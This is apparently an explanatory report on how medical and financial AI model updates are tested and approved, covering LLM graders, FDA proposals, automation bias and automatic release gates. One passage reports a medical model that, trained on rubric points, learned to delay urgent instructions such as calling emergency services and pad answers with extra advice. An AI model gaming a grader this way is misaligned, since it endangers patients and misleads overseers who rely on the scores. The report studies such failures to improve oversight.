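Suzuki's tests showed that the way a server groups requests can change a model's answers. On multiple-choice questions, regrouping changed less than 1% of Qwen's and Llama's answers. Usama and Qadir then tried 2,000 open-ended chat prompts and had another language model judge whether the substance of each response had changed. Regrouping alone changed 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's. Long responses amplify the small rounding differences that regrouping causes.

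A test cannot certify that an update keeps leakage within a 5% limit if the incumbent model differs from itself by 10% or more. Updates without anchoring changed 40–51% of responses, and updates with anchoring changed 23–40%. None of them was certified, even at a 10% limit.

Software that makes the arithmetic independent of grouping would remove one source of variation but probably not solve the problem, because a tiny random change to the weights also altered the substance of 23% of Qwen's responses and 28% of Llama's. Usama and Qadir suggest measuring how far an update's effect exceeds that background level, but they have not developed a test to do so. They also did not check the judging model's judgments against people's.

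### Which method answers which question

| Question | Method | Labels needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the best of many candidates really better than the incumbent? | BRIDGE | Those the developer already has | Whether one slice has become worse |
| Can the validator rule out a serious loss on every slice? | Non-inferiority test (Zhang and colleagues) | New cases from every slice | Harm in slices nobody defined |
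| Is the candidate worse than the incumbent on live inputs? | DISCERN | Only for disagreements, and sometimes none | Cases that both models miss |
| Did behaviour change only where the developer announced? | Declared change envelope | None | Whether the changes are improvements |
| Have many small updates worn the model down? | Comparison with every approved version (Feng and colleagues) | New cases, run through all those versions | What happens when the patients change |

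For the X-ray model, the developer would consider the BRIDGE question before proposing a candidate. The validator would then test the candidate against the fixed limits and run it in shadow mode beside the incumbent, with separate tolerances for missed cases and false alarms. The validator could also check for bio-creep by running the same labelled images through every approved version, if all of them were kept in working order. Declaring an envelope would be worthwhile only for an update aimed at part of the inputs, such as images from one hospital or one make of machine.

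## Using AI to evaluate and approve models

Usama and Qadir used another language model to check whether an update had changed the substance of a chat model's responses. Developers increasingly give such judgments to AI systems, because models write far more text than experts can read. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) report in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that one vendor's software drafts notes on more than a million medical appointments a week. If the hospitals in the invented example added a language model that drafted a report on each of the day's 2,000 X-rays, radiologists would need about 67 hours a day to check all the drafts at two minutes each.

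### Grading free-form answers

An AI grader, or LLM judge, is a model that scores another system's output against written criteria (a rubric). For the draft reports, one criterion might be that the draft mentions every serious finding. Ordinary code can check anything with a definite answer, such as whether a drug dose was calculated correctly.

How well AI graders agree with experts depends heavily on the kind of judgment they have to make. In a 2026 study by Gershon and colleagues, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, AI graders and physicians rated answers from a system that advises on children's care. The AI graders agreed with the physicians on a graded safety scale, but when they had to choose between "pass" and "fail", they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

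Graders are especially poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues removed one fact from each of a set of clinical notes and tested eight grader designs on them. The graders distinguished intact notes from shortened ones only slightly better than chance, though they were good at detecting added or altered facts. Telling them to check for completeness did not help. Making them look in the note for each fact from the conversation helped, but only partly. A grader of X-ray reports with the same weakness would catch an invented collapsed lung in a draft but might pass a draft that omits a real one.

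Experts sometimes disagree with each other too. In a study of 124 urology consultations, three urologists often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose opinion counted as correct. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that experts settle on an answer when a question has only one right answer, such as whether a draft mentions the collapsed lung. On questions that may not have one right answer, such as whether a draft is detailed enough, a grader can only be expected to fall within the range of expert opinion.

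In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI graders, 13 did not validate the graders against human experts, and the others used a median of three experts.

### Writing tests and safety cases

AI systems can also produce thousands of test cases, but somebody has to know the right answers. If one model writes both the questions and the answers, any mistaken assumption will appear in both.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, avoid this problem by using simulated data with known answers. They tested AI agents that analyse studies, for example to decide whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. Their software simulates studies of products that are not equivalent, so an agent that declares them equivalent is wrong, and no expert has to label the data. A generator of artificial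 chest X-rays would have the same advantage if its images resembled those of real patients.

AI can also write the rubric. ClinAlign, a 2026 study, compared rubrics drafted by software with rubrics revised by physicians, but only by their effect on benchmark scores. A rubric's wording matters because a grader cannot penalise an error that no criterion covers. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note can pass if the rubric does not mention follow-up instructions.

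Language models are well suited to drafting safety cases because much of the work is matching claims to stored evidence. Ordinary software can then check that each cited record exists and contains the figure in the claim. Finding what is missing is harder. The X-ray safety case had five claims but omitted the patients with pneumonia whose images move down the list. Graders of clinical notes were worse at detecting omissions than any other kind of fault.

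The partial remedy for clinical notes could be adapted to safety cases. The AI system could check the case for each hazard on a list drawn from incident reports and standards. It would find known hazards that the developer forgot, but not hazards that were also missing from the list. To measure how well this works, the safety board could delete several claims from a finished case and count how many deletions the AI system and a group of experts each notice. Results from clinical notes justify running this test but can't replace it, because safety cases are more structured.

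### Why graders go wrong

A grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, especially if both learned from similar text. Using several graders helps only if their mistakes differ, and the same was true of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. In the study of children's care, the graders agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of different models matched the physicians no better than the best single grader did.

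A grader also changes when its vendor updates the underlying model, even if the product keeps its name. Small changes by its users can matter as much. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Sun and colleagues cite a similar jump in an agent that tests hypotheses. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the agent's rate of false findings on one benchmark from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%. The hospitals would therefore need to record the grader's model version, instructions, rubric and settings with every score, and audit the grader again after any change.

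The most troublesome failures arise when developers use the scores to improve a model. Training then rewards any answer the grader scores highly, even when the score is wrong. In one study of medical consultations, the reward was the total points earned on a rubric. The model learned to delay the most important instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

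The same thing can happen without training, because a team that tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score is also selecting for the grader's biases. One prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one grader, but by only 13.1 when scored by a grader from another model family. It also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want experts to compare the changed system with its predecessor on sealed cases, without knowing which version wrote which answer or how the grader scored it.

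### Auditing a grader with expert labels

Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a grader when serious errors are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. One grader passes every note, while another fails all five unsafe notes and five safe ones. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, but only the second is useful.

An audit has to include drafts that the grader passed. In the invented example, suppose the grader fails 100 of a day's 2,000 draft reports, which suggests an error rate of 5%. Radiologists check all 100 and find serious errors in 80. They also check a random 380 of the 1,900 drafts that passed and find serious errors in 19, or 5%. At that rate, about 95 of the 1,900 have serious errors.

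| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader fails the draft | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Grader passes the draft | about 95 | about 1,805 | 1,900 |

The corrected error rate is 175 in 2,000, or 8.75%. The grader judges 94% of the drafts correctly but catches only 46% of the serious errors. If the radiologists had checked only the drafts it failed, they would have concluded that it was slightly too strict. The estimate of 95 missed errors is based on just 19 observed errors, so the true error rate could be from roughly 7% to 11%.

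The hospitals can use the audit to correct the grader's figures on later days. If $q$ is the share of drafts it fails, $s$ the share of serious errors it catches and $a$ the share of good drafts it wrongly fails, the estimated error rate is

$$\pi = \frac{q-a}{s-a}$$

Here $s$ is 80/175, or 0.457, and $a$ is 20/1,825, or 0.011. If the grader fails 140 drafts on a later day, $q$ is 0.07 and the estimated error rate is about 13%, nearly twice what the grader reports.

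This correction works only while $s$ and $a$ stay the same. An update to the grader can change them, and so can an update to the model that writes the drafts, if the new version makes errors that are harder to spot. Rescoring a fixed set of labelled drafts reveals a change in the grader but doesn't measure its accuracy on new kinds of draft, so radiologists also have to keep labelling a few new drafts without seeing the grader's verdicts.

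### What the FDA is asking

The FDA's guidance on change control plans requires manufacturers to keep test data separate and justify how they determine the right answers, but it sets no standard for AI graders. The agency took up the subject in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal.

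*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, describes an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standardised tests, then be tested in increasingly realistic clinical settings, and be monitored afterwards. The experts who judge its answers should be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA would expect the same independence of a language model used in their place.

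In one of the paper's 26 questions, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the monitoring after release. It also asks how to evaluate such an agent. These questions matter more because the FDA is also asking whether it could accept greater uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If AI graders did that monitoring and missed half the serious errors, as in the invented audit, the agency would have accepted the extra uncertainty in return for much less protection than it expected.

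The paper does not specify what evidence a manufacturer needs when it chooses a change because a grader scored the change highly. When an approved plan covers such a change, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that the manufacturer document an independent clinical evaluation.

RAPS's *GenAI* reported "competing views" among the more than 500 comments submitted by then. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, wants tests of specific clinical tasks instead of general competence, and standards written with industry. It also wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before it affects care. Groups representing hospitals and doctors argue that developers should answer for a device's safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical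 devices*). These positions are hard to combine because a manufacturer could argue that the doctor's review makes its device less risky, while the doctor disclaims responsibility for the device's mistakes.

Innolitics, which sells help with such applications, supports both AI graders and the shift towards monitoring. It suggests having experts label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and letting a grader calibrated on those labels do the rest. Device makers have been less keen on outside evaluators. RAPS reported that their trade association, AdvaMed, argued in an earlier consultation that third-party laboratories might duplicate the FDA's work and lack the context to judge a product properly. Formal rules may take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

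### Human approval and automation bias

Many governance schemes rely on a person to approve what the software recommends. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, weakens this safeguard.

Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These figures may not apply exactly to model approval, but a validator who sees a green "pass" before opening the evidence is in much the same position.

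Suppose automated checks wrongly pass five faulty updates over several years, and a reviewer who judged each update without seeing the checks' results would catch four. If seeing "pass" first halves the number caught, the reviewer catches two and signs off on the others, so three reach patients instead of one.

Reviewers can more easily disagree with the machine if they write down their own conclusion before seeing its conclusion. They also need the underlying evidence, such as the 32 X-rays that only the new model missed, and enough time to examine it. A reviewer whose manager treats every refusal as a delay will probably refuse less often. Most of these measures are sensible precautions that trials have not shown to work for model approval. A hospital can test its own reviewers by occasionally giving them an update with a known fault, without telling them. Without such tests, it cannot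 tell whether a reviewer approved 50 updates in a row because they were all good or because the reviewer had stopped reading the evidence.

### Automatic approval or a named signature

For some systems, software can offer a guarantee that a committee can't. Sun and colleagues tested an automatic gate for updates on the drug-study agent and on another agent that decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this process 20 times. The agents were supposed to reach false positive conclusions no more than 5% of the time. When every update went live unchecked, the rate reached 9.8% for the drug studies and 18.3% for the shop. With the gate, it never exceeded 4.5%.

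The gate tests every new version on freshly simulated data, so the developer cannot tune an update to old test cases. It also has a fixed budget of 0.5% for the chance of ever releasing a version that exceeds the limit. Update number $r$ may use a share

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

of nearly all that budget, which comes to 61% for the first update, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The shares add up to 1 however long the series continues, so the limit holds for any number of updates. Later updates face stricter tests and need more simulated data, but the amount grows slowly. The caution cost little. The gated agents kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with the best choice of safe updates.

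The guarantee covers only the situations the software simulates. It works for drug studies because statisticians can specify what a study of two non-equivalent products looks like. Nobody can do that for every patient with a collapsed lung, so the X-ray model would still need real, labelled cases.

A named approver can refuse a model for a reason that is not in the rules. A radiologist, for example, might object to an update that more than doubles false alarms but stays within the 5% limit, because staff would stop trusting the flags. Patients and regulators also need someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. Holding the approver responsible only makes sense if they had a real chance to refuse. If they routinely sign off on every model that passes the approval gate, the signature mainly shifts blame to them from the people who designed the gate.

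Automatic approval is reasonable for an update when a plan already lists the change, the tests have reliable answers and the hospital can reverse the update quickly. A named person would then sign and be responsible for the plan and its limits, instead of signing each release. This would save only four signatures a year for the X-ray model. It would save many more for the model that drafts reports if its developer adjusts the prompt every few days, but those updates depend on an AI grader, so they do not yet have reliable answers to test against.

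### Could an AI system supply effective challenge?

Bank regulators expect models to face "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. Under the 2011 guidance that SR 26-2 replaced, effective challenge depended on the reviewers' competence, incentives and influence. These are useful tests for an AI reviewer too.

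An AI system can already recalculate every figure in a validation report, try thousands of unusual inputs and compare the documentation with the code, without getting tired. The studies of clinical notes suggest that it is less likely to notice an unstated assumption that an experienced radiologist might see at once, such as that the test patients had not yet received chest tubes.

An AI reviewer has no bonus that depends on the launch, but whoever chooses its model and writes its instructions can still bias the review. As in the audit of note-writing systems, a developer who controls the instructions can largely control how severe the criticism is. The validator should therefore write the instructions, and the developer should not be able to rerun the review until the result is favorable.

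A reviewer's influence has to come from the organisation. Software can block a release, but a manager with the right permissions can override the block, and the software cannot take the matter to the board. A bank could require the developer to answer each of the AI reviewer's objections in writing and give a human validator the authority to reject the answers. That authority would make the challenge effective, even with the AI reviewer contributing much of the criticism. The bank would also have to assess the AI reviewer, with little help from SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI.
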